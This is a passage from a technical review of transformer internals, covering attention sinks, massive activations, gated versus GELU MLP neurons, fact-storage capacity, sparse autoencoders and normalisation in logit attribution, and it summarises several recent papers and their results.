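Even those need some caution, because the small model has 80 heads, so a single head that slips from 0.31 to 0.29 lowers the result by more than a percentage point. Neither team reports repeating a run with another seed. The best available hint about chance variation comes from four runs in which Gu and colleagues changed only the batch size. The share of heads with sinks ranged from 16.2% to 18.2% without a clear trend, so I would not draw conclusions from differences of two or three points in their other results.

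The random seed affects massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three seeds of Pythia 410M and found no overlap among the three largest coordinates at the sink token. Across the paper's models, the number of coordinates with massive activations, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also varied with the seed.

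### Position, MLP and head size

Sinks formed under every position scheme that Gu and colleagues tried.

| Position scheme | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors, as in GPT-2 | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Fixed sinusoidal vectors | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

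The model with distance biases trained badly, so its figure is hard to interpret. Among the other models, the two position schemes that add a vector to the input produced sinks in about a third of heads, and the remaining three produced them in about a fifth. A plausible reason is that an added position vector marks the first token before the first layer, whereas the other models can distinguish it only through the causal mask. The same difference doesn't appear in released models. GPT-2 XL, which adds position vectors, has first-token sinks in a smaller share of its heads than Llama 2 7B, which doesn't add them.

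Sun and colleagues changed the MLP and the normalisation of the 7B model. The table gives the largest activation they found in each case.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU MLPs | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer in place of each MLP | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention layers in place of MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
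| RMSNorm also on block outputs | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| RMSNorm on outputs, queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Dynamic tanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

GELU MLPs produce massive activations almost as large as those SwiGLU MLPs produce. In models without either kind of MLP, the largest values build up gradually over several layers and stay much smaller.

GELU also seems to produce far more sinks than SwiGLU in this table, but the order is reversed in the small models, with 14.76% for GELU and 18.18% for SwiGLU. All six activation functions that Gu and colleagues tested fell between 13.9% and 18.2%. The 23-point gap at 7B is harder to dismiss than those differences, but it comes from one run of each model. I don't think we know which MLP produces more sinks.

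Head size has a clearer effect. When Sun and colleagues increased the size of each head from 8 to 128 while keeping 32 heads, the share of heads with sinks rose at every step, from 4.1% to 46.0%, and the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. They attribute this to larger heads having more room to separate the sink's key from all the others. Smaller heads also weakened the whole model, with a perplexity of 11.3 at size 8, so the researchers ran a second comparison that kept head size times number of heads at 4,096.

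| Head size / number of heads | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 512 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 / 256 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 / 128 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 / 64 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 / 32 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 / 16 | 52.1% | 10.1 |

Most of the increase in sinks occurs below head size 64. GPT-2's heads have size 64 and Llama's usually have size 128, so this difference should have little effect on how common sinks are. The small models show no trend between head sizes 96 and 768, but these are all above the range where size matters most.

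### Moving or replacing the normalisation

Adding RMSNorm to the output of each block cut the largest activation by 86% but barely changed the share of heads with sinks. This limits how much one block can add to the residual stream, so an early MLP can no longer write a value in the thousands in one step. Gemma 4 and Trinity normalise both the inputs and outputs of their blocks, so they should have smaller massive activations than Llama and still have sinks, though other components, such as Trinity's gates, could change this.

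The lowest value in the table, 92, comes from a model that normalises queries and keys instead of the block's input. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But adding QK-norm alone doesn't eliminate them, since Qwen3 uses both QK-norm and RMSNorm on its block inputs and still develops massive activations.

Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in 13.54% of heads in a model with the older post-norm arrangement, which normalises the residual stream after each addition. The model still had massive activations, but only in the sum just before each normalisation, so they would not be visible in the normalised vectors passed between blocks.

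Dynamic tanh drops normalisation in the usual sense. It computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

separately for each coordinate, so one large coordinate can't shrink the others. The model still formed sinks in 61.0% of its heads. This is the best evidence that a sink doesn't need the route from a massive activation through normalisation to a fixed key, which both GPT-2 and Llama use.

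Results differ on whether dynamic tanh makes a model worse. In the 7B runs, it matched RMSNorm's perplexity. But in 2-billion-parameter models that Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained on 120 billion tokens, dynamic tanh raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. Their normal learning rate was 0.0043. The dynamic tanh model diverged even at 0.001, so they trained it at 0.0005, while the 7B runs used 0.0003 throughout. RMSNorm's advantage may therefore be mostly that it tolerates high learning rates, and some of the gap in loss could come from the lower rate.

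### Scoring only later positions

Sun and colleagues also changed which positions count towards the training loss. A model whose loss starts at position 1,024 still reads the first 1,023 tokens but is not directly trained to predict them.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
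| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The paper suggests that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts. On this view, a head that is useful for nearby words attends to the first token to reduce the influence of distant words, and this is unnecessary when the model trains only on long contexts.

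Sun and colleagues state that they always compute the sink ratio over 64 tokens. If so, the last four rows describe attention only at positions where the models were never trained to predict anything. These models may have strong sinks at position 3,000, where they were trained to predict, and the measure would miss them. The results show that early positions form few sinks without their own training signal, but not yet that long-context prediction needs few sinks.

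Surprisingly, the massive activations grew about tenfold in three of the four runs in which measured sinks nearly disappeared. These three runs seem to show the reverse of the normalisation runs, which produced sinks with small activations.

### An extra key, or weights that need not sum to one

None of the changes so far gives an attention head another way to contribute little. When a model's heads have another way to do so, sinks at the first token mostly disappear.

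Gu and colleagues gave each head one additional learned key $k^*$ with a value vector of zero. They call this a key bias, but unlike GPT-2's $b_K$ it does affect attention. With the extra key, the weight on token $j$ becomes

$$a_{t,j}=\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{e^{q_t\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_h}}+\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head. No head had a sink at the first token any more, while 73.34% had one at the extra key, and the validation loss was 3.72 against 3.73. The massive activations disappeared too. The extra key attracted four times as many heads as the first token had in the baseline, so many more heads could make use of a sink than had managed to build one.

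A learned value vector without a key had almost no effect, leaving first-token sinks in 17.53% of heads. When the extra key had a fixed value vector of length 20 along one coordinate, only 1.51% of heads used that key as a sink and 25.88% went back to the first token. A useful sink evidently needs a value vector that adds almost nothing to the output, which fits the short value vectors researchers find at the first token in trained models.

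Sigmoid attention removes the constraint on the weights altogether. The head's output is

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\sigma(s_{t,j})\,v_j$$

and if no earlier token is useful, all the weights can be near zero. First-token sinks fell to 0.44% of heads. (To compute this figure, the team divided the weights by their sum afterwards, since the threshold assumes that they add up to one.) When the model itself divided by the sum during training, the figure was 30.24%. These two models use the same sigmoid and differ only in the division, which makes this the cleanest test of what causes sinks. At one billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid lowered the share from 45.11% to 2.46%, with a slightly higher loss of 3.10 against 3.07.

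### Gates

Gated attention, as in Trinity, scales the heads' outputs by numbers between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues varied what the gate depends on.

| Gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one gate per coordinate | 4.5% | 202 |
| Hidden state, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constant per coordinate | 42.2% | 1,922 |
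| Position only | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding only | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2. A gate prevents sinks only if it can close one head while leaving another open, and can vary with the context. A sink does the same, since how much a head attends to the first token depends on the current query.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already found this in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and grouped-query attention, trained on 400 billion tokens. Averaged over all heads and layers, the first token received 46.7% of attention without a gate and 4.8% with one. The 46.7% is close to the 7B baseline's 46.0% only by coincidence, since the first figure is an average amount of attention and the second is a share of heads. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never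 close, the first token received 45.1% of attention.

The gate also improved the model, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A version with one gate per head reached 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters, so model size does not explain the improvement. When 1.7-billion-parameter models had their context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.82 on a long-context benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.65.

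Adding a gate to the value vectors reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 125. Attention to the first token fell proportionally much less, by more than a third to 29.7%, though the paper describes it as not reduced.

### Released models

Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared released models and found no prominent massive activations in Qwen3-Next or gpt-oss. They found a similar pattern for sinks. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, which have neither gates nor a learned sink term, have sinks at the first token. Sinks are weaker in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, and absent from real tokens in gpt-oss, which has a learned sink term. This term is a simpler version of the extra key, with a constant $c$ for each head instead of a score that depends on the query.

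Trinity, A.X K2 and Qwen3.5 also have gates, so I expect them to have weak sinks, though this comparison didn't include them. If Qwen3.5's sinks are weak, I would attribute that to the gates, since replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones doesn't seem to be enough to weaken sinks. Jamba, an earlier hybrid, has attention in only four of its 32 layers, yet Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in 88% of the heads in those four layers.

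Gu and colleagues also trained a model with windowed attention. They found that when the first token was outside a token's window, the oldest token still in the window did not become a sink in its place. Sinks also became rare when the window was small. A learned term like the one in gpt-oss is available at every position, which may be useful in that model's layers with 128-token windows.

Gating attention doesn't remove every large activation. In the 2B models, it lowered the peak from 6,000 to 2,800, a much weaker effect than in the other two studies. The remaining outliers are mainly residual sinks, which are large at nearly all tokens and have a different cause. Someone who records only a model's largest value could mistake a residual sink for a massive activation at the first token.

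### Which changes affect existence and which affect strength

The two main papers seem to contradict each other. Gu and colleagues conclude that position encoding, MLP type, where normalisation is placed and the number of heads don't affect whether sinks emerge. Sun and colleagues call head size the dominant architectural factor and treat normalisation as a way to separate sinks from massive activations.

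Most of the conflict between the two sets of results disappears when we separate whether sinks emerge from how strong they are. In the small models, sinks emerged under every one of those changes, but their share ranged from 10.68% to 35.53%. It is therefore correct that the changes do "not affect the emergence" of sinks, although they do affect their strength. Changing the MLP or the normalisation never eliminated sinks in the 7B runs either. In both sets, sinks nearly disappeared when a head could reduce its output by other means. The two sets still disagree on the order of GELU and SwiGLU, which only repeated runs can settle.

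GPT-2's learned position embeddings, GELU MLPs and smaller heads are therefore poor reasons to doubt that its sinks have counterparts in Llama or Qwen3. There is good reason for doubt when a model has an attention gate or a learned sink term. The percentages from one model shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

### Why heads need a way to do little

Suppose a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to a first token whose value vector is close to zero. Let $\bar v_t$ be the average of the other values, weighted by attention. Then

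$$o_t = a\,v_1+(1-a)\,\bar v_t\approx(1-a)\,\bar v_t$$

so the sink works as a volume control. A gate multiplies the output in the same way. Several explanations of sinks agree on this much and differ on why turning the volume down is useful.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require attention sinks. In the paper's task, one token in each sequence is a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero at every other position. The theorem states that in a model with one softmax attention layer, as the worst-case error approaches zero, attention from every non-trigger position to the start token approaches 1, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

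The proof works by contradiction. If the head gives non-negligible weight to an ordinary token when it should output zero, that token's value vector must be nearly zero. Because token contents are random, this would have to hold for many tokens with different contents, so the value matrix would erase the differences between them. But the head needs those differences to compute the average at the trigger. The attention must therefore go to the start token, which has no content that the head needs to preserve. Unnormalised ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token, and the models that Ran-Milo trained behaved as the theorems predict.

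Heads in real models do something similar, such as Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, but the theorem doesn't establish how many heads in a language model do this. For a model with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. The theorem is also compatible with the finding that suppressing sinks does no harm, because its assumptions exclude models with gates.

A second explanation concerns the whole network. Attention averages vectors, so many layers of it could make all tokens look alike. As McClendon and colleagues summarise it, Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attending to the first token limits this mixing and so keeps representations in long contexts from becoming too similar. By the formula above, at $a$ = 0.56, roughly GPT-2's average in its middle layers, a head passes on 44% of what it would otherwise add. After five such heads in a row,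 an influence has 1.6% of the strength it would have without sinks.

Sinks are rare in models with small windows, which fits the idea that sinks limit mixing between tokens, since these models have less to mix. The runs that scored only later positions seem to count against this idea, because sinks should matter most in long contexts, but the 64-token measurement makes them a weak test. Gated models can't settle the question, because a gate can also limit mixing. A better experiment would measure how similar token vectors become at each layer in models that differ only in whether attention heads can reduce their own output.

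### Rescaling and gradients

Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain sinks, like large coordinates, as a form of rescaling. A high score at the first token enlarges the softmax denominator, which shrinks the attention weights on the other tokens. To test whether models depend on rescaling, they capped values in the residual stream during training.

| Cap on activations | Final loss without gated attention | Final loss with gated attention |
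|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 10 | diverged | 1.960 |

A cap of 100 also made the ungated model diverge. When the heads had gates, even the tightest cap did little harm. This fits the idea that outliers serve a function that a gate can serve instead. It also explains why Sun and colleagues could remove massive activations without hurting the model. Their changes were part of the architecture from the start and left the model free to find another solution, whereas a cap blocks the usual solution without providing an alternative.

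However, capping normally also stops gradients from flowing through the capped coordinates, which could destabilise training on its own. Adding a gate after each RMSNorm is gentler. In the model with gated attention, it lowered the peak from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know why training needs rescaling.

Gradient regulation, the account that Chen and colleagues propose, explains massive activations and takes the sinks as given: the first token's large vector weakens the gradients that collect there. Besides the version that altered only gradients, they trained models in which each value vector $v$ becomes

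$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

with a learned $C$ for each head. Short value vectors, such as the first token's, shrink further and pass back much less gradient. In the 0.3B model, the typical ratio between the first token's gradient and that of other early tokens fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Sinks stayed strong at 0.3B and 1B, while the first token's activations shrank. The five seeds in this paper belong to a retrieval test and not to training, so here too each model comes from a single run.

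McClendon and colleagues add a different kind of support. They removed large coordinates at the sink token one at a time and found that the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, so no single coordinate is special. They also point out that the theory sets a minimum size for the vector but can't explain why activations stop growing.

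The value gate in the 15B models may work for the same reason. It can close at the first token and block most of the gradient there, which would explain why massive activations shrank much more than the sinks. The effect of a gate on the head's output is harder to interpret. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) notes that this gate also scales down the gradients that reach the first token's value, and reports that in Pythia 410M it reduced attention concentration, those gradients and massive activations. Because all three fell together, the result doesn't show which reduction caused which.

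The models trained with loss only on later positions are the hardest to explain by gradient regulation. They had few measured sinks but the largest activations of all, although without a sink there should be little gradient to suppress. This result would fit gradient regulation if later tokens in those models attend heavily to the first token, since all of the training signal came from those later positions. Measuring attention beyond position 1,024 would show whether they do, and whether long-context training eliminates sinks.

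## Neurons in GELU and gated MLPs

Attention sinks and massive activations form in models with either GELU or SwiGLU MLPs. The choice of MLP matters more for research on single neurons, because a method that describes GPT-2's neurons well can misdescribe a neuron in Llama or Qwen3.

### How to read a GPT-2 neuron

A GPT-2 neuron has one input vector, an activation that is either positive or close to zero, and one output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$. To describe the neuron, a researcher needs to find which texts activate it and what it adds to the residual stream when active.

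*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement to a memory. In this account, the input vector is a key that matches a pattern in the text, and the output vector is a value that represents the tokens likely to come next. The activation, which the paper treats as non-negative, sets how much of the value the layer retrieves.

Multiplying $w_{\text{out}}$ by the output embedding matrix estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. The estimate leaves out later layers and the final LayerNorm, so it works best near the end of the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) applies this method to models with GPT-2's architecture. One neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the logits of tokens that contain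 an opening parenthesis. Neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become common after the halfway point, but in the last layers, neurons that suppress such a set outnumber them. Much the same pattern appears in five Pythia models, so GPT-2's tied embeddings don't explain it.

Even in GPT-2, the texts that activate a neuron can seem to contradict its effect on the output. The suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron that suppresses years, for example, activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and so keeps the model from being too confident.

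### Two readings and two signs

A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector $g$, a linear input vector $u$ and an output vector $w$. Its activation is

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot\tilde{x})\,(u\cdot\tilde{x})$$

Suppose a neuron's gate reading $g\cdot\tilde{x}$ is 3 on texts about the American coasts and −1 on other texts, and its linear reading $u\cdot\tilde{x}$ is 2 for anything eastern and −2 for anything western.

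| Text | Gate reading | SiLU of gate reading | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| West Coast | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| Other, eastern | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| Other, western | −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

The neuron adds $5.72\,w$ to the stream for the East Coast and subtracts the same amount for the West Coast. A list of its highest-activating texts would include only texts about the East Coast. Someone who relied on the list would call it an East Coast neuron and expect removing it to make no difference to a text about Seattle, where it changes the stream by just as much.

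Which coast appears on the list is also arbitrary. If we replace $u$ with $-u$ and $w$ with $-w$, every activation changes sign, but the neuron adds the same vector to the stream, so the model's output doesn't change. The list now contains only the West Coast. GPT-2's neurons don't have this symmetry.

The texts on such a list may also be there for different reasons. SiLU falls to about −0.28 when the gate reading is −1.28, and the linear reading has no limit. If the linear reading is −20, the activation is 5.6, nearly as high as for the East Coast, even though the gate is almost closed.

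In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds to different places with opposite signs. The texts with its highest activations include some about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and those with its lowest include some about Portland and Puget Sound. They therefore collected separate lists of texts for positive and negative activations, and used a language model to describe each sign separately for all 458,752 neurons in the model.

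Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these descriptions and mark each neuron with the sign of its activation. One of their main examples, neuron 8079 in layer 23, helps the model name state capitals when its activation is negative. They multiplied this activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, at least one factor changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A list of the neuron's highest-activating texts would have missed this role because the activation is negative.

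### Six classes of gated neuron

A neuron's weights are also enough to compare what it reads with what it writes, so the comparison doesn't require running the model on text. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) sorts neurons by two cosine similarities, with a threshold of 0.5. The sign of $\cos(g,w)$ doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $w$ reverses it without changing the neuron's output.

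| | $g$ and $w$ aligned, in either direction | $g$ and $w$ not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos(u,w)$ above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| $\cos(u,w)$ below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| $\cos(u,w)$ in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron detects a direction and removes some of it. In the conditional versions, the gate detects something else. For example, $u$ and $w$ might both represent the word "review" while the gate detects that a verb should come next. The neuron then strengthens or weakens "review" only where a verb should follow. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate vector, and the linear reading sets the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

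Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of the neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median of $\cos(u,w)$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, where proportional change and depletion neurons are more common. Enrichment in the early layers may help the model add related facts about a word, but Gerstner and Schütze leave ablation tests of this to future work.

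The 0.5 threshold hides some of the structure. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as orthogonal even though its input and output are clearly related. For comparison, two random vectors of width 3,072, the width of Llama 3.2 3B, typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. According to the paper, the cosines in the orthogonal class also don't cluster around zero.

In most neurons, $g$ and $u$ are close to orthogonal, but they may still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A gated neuron with these vectors as $g$ and $u$ has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. A GELU neuron with one input vector and no bias would respond over half the plane. The paper calls this double checking, and it lets a gated neuron detect a concept more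 precisely.

The class names describe a neuron's weights, which don't always match its effect. In OLMo 7B, neuron 9634 in the last layer is a depletion neuron for "again". After the word "once", where "again" is plausible, its gate reading is slightly negative and its linear reading is positive, as in the third row of the coast table. Its activation is therefore negative, which makes "again" more likely. Interpretability researchers have often treated GELU and SiLU as zero for all negative inputs, which would hide this effect.

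The order of the layers seems to differ in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the first quarter of the network and activate on a large share of tokens. They also examined Pythia-160M, which uses RoPE, so position encoding probably isn't the reason. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. That may be right, but their models are also mostly much larger than GPT-2 and were trained on different data. Sun and colleagues trained two 7B models that differ only in whether their MLPs use GELU or SwiGLU, and computing the cosines between input and output vectors in those models would be a much better test.

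### Neurons that recur across seeds

To find out how many neurons are particular to one training run, Gurnee and colleagues compared five models with GPT-2's architecture that differ only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For neuron $i$ in one model, they took the best correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ in each of the other four models, and subtracted a baseline:

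$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

The baseline $\bar\rho$ uses random mixtures of the other model's neurons from the same layer. It corrects for good matches that occur by chance among tens of thousands of candidates and shows whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5, though it acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons pass. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 do, or 1.27% (the paper prints 1.23%), and in Pythia-160M, 1.26% do. GPT-2 medium's lower share may not be due to its larger size, since Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small but has about the same share as GPT-2 medium.

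Universal neurons are much easier to interpret than the rest. The most common kind responds to a single word or word fragment. Others respond to the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. The paper also describes neurons that act through the final LayerNorm and others that control how strongly a head uses its attention sink. In GPT-2 medium, removing the positive activation of neuron 3594 in layer 4 made one head in the next layer attend less to the first token and produce a larger output.

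*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% stayed universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, so they matter for prediction.

Researchers don't seem to have repeated this count across seeds of a gated model. The same formula would miss many matches there, because two models could learn the same neuron with opposite signs of $u$ and $w$. The two neurons' activations would then have a correlation of −1, so a search for the highest correlation would miss the pair. Nothing in training favours either sign, so this should happen to about half of all matching pairs. Taking the absolute value of the correlation would fix the problem.

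A small share of matching neurons wouldn't show that two models compute different things, because different sets of neurons can change the same answer even within one model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on seven questions that need a chain of facts. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons changed the answer to six of the seven questions in each model, while replacing 12 random ones never did. Subsets of one to eight of the selected neurons were enough. For one question in Qwen3, four in Llama and five in Gemma, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

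### How many facts each design stores

The key-value account suggests that MLPs hold much of a model's knowledge, so switching to gated MLPs could affect how much it can store. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested this by training models on invented biographies. Their version of GPT-2 has no dropout and uses RoPE, so it has the same type of position encoding as the Llama-style models.

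Each person has a name and six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. The attributes are nearly all random, so a model can't guess them from general knowledge, and together with the person's pronoun they amount to 47.6 bits. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

$$R=\frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0+\log_2 S_0-\frac{p_1+p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

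Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's losses on names and attributes. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the losses to bits. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and each person's attributes contribute the full 47.6 bits. If it assigns equal probability to every set of attributes, $p_2$ equals $\ln S_0$ and the attributes contribute zero bits.

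When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models all stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the biographies of about 3.8 million people. GPT-2 models without MLPs also reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. A description of every neuron therefore might not show where a model stores facts.

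When each fact appeared 100 times, GPT-2 stored about 1 bit per parameter, and the capacity of Llama and Mistral models could be 1.3 times lower, even with well-chosen learning rates. To find the cause, the researchers changed the Llama design back towards GPT-2 step by step. After tying the embeddings, they replaced the gated MLP with an ordinary one but kept the SiLU activation. This noticeably raised the capacity of the larger models. The smallest models also needed GPT-2's tokenizer, which can treat a year as one token, while Llama's splits it into digits. Changing SiLU to GELU or adding biases to the normalisation made no noticeable difference.

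This is good evidence that gating slows the learning of facts in these models, because the rest of the design stayed fixed. The researchers think gated MLPs need more time because they are less stable to train. The disadvantage disappears for facts that appear often, and gating can still help with other things.

### Learned features in place of neurons

If researchers describe a model by learned features instead of neurons, the type of MLP might matter less. In a typical sparse autoencoder, each feature has the form

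$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(e\cdot x+b)$$

and contributes $f\,d$ to the reconstruction, where $e$ and $d$ are learned vectors. It has one input direction, an activation that is never negative and one output direction, much like a GPT-2 neuron. The autoencoder can represent the coast neuron's two signs as two features. A transcoder goes further, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input and so replaces the gated computation with units of this simpler form.

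The replacement is only approximate, though. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders capture 59% of the variance of MLP outputs in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 70% in one of Gemma 2 2B. They also tested how easy the units are to describe. A language model summarised the texts that activate a unit, then used its summary to predict where the unit would activate in new texts. A score of 1 means all its predictions were right.

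| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, keeping the ten highest activations per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random, untrained weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Learned features score higher than neurons, but keeping only the ten highest activations nearly closes the gap. The untrained neurons also score surprisingly well, so I would not read much into small differences. One of the paper's authors also judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features.

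These tests probably underrate gated neurons. Under the paper's definitions, a unit is active only when its value is positive, so the tests would miss half of what the coast neuron does. The same problem affects a comparison of output vectors, in which 41% of Gemma's neurons had no transcoder feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. That comparison used the highest cosine similarity, so it would miss a feature that matches a neuron's output when its activation is negative.

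Arora and colleagues kept track of signs and got better results for neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". Circuits of autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output in place of neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger.

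Tracing a circuit through a gated MLP also requires a correction that GPT-2 doesn't need. A common way to estimate how much a quantity contributes to a result is to multiply it by the result's gradient. But an activation $a=st$, where $s$ comes from the gate and $t$ is the linear reading, gives

$$s\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial s}+t\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial t}=2st=2a$$

so the two contributions add up to twice the activation. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at this multiplication. They also suggest that gating may let a model pack in more features while keeping its activations sparse, but they didn't compare gated models with ungated ones.

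Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, using 10 million prompts to look for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six greatly changed the predictions for most prompts ending in "an". Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six and four that are important for many prompts) left the predictions nearly unchanged. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing. This is roughly what one would expect if several neurons detect the same thing with partly independent errors, which is how Gurnee and colleagues explain near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2.

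Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their search missed.

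## LayerNorm, RMSNorm and tracing a component's effect

Researchers multiply the outputs of attention heads and whole blocks by the output matrix, as they do with single neurons, to find the components behind a prediction. They call this direct logit attribution. But a normalisation layer between the residual stream and the output matrix divides every component's output by a number that depends on all the components together, so a component's effect on the prediction can't be calculated from its output alone. Llama has the same problem as GPT-2, because RMSNorm also uses such a divisor.

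### One divisor for every component

After the last layer, the stream $r$ is a sum of component outputs $c_i$. If the final normalisation divided by a fixed number $S$, the logit of a token with output vector $w$ would split exactly:

$$\frac{w\cdot r}{S}=\sum_i \frac{w\cdot c_i}{S}$$

Direct logit attribution takes $S$ from the actual run and treats it as a constant. But $S$ measures the size of $r$, so removing a component changes $S$.

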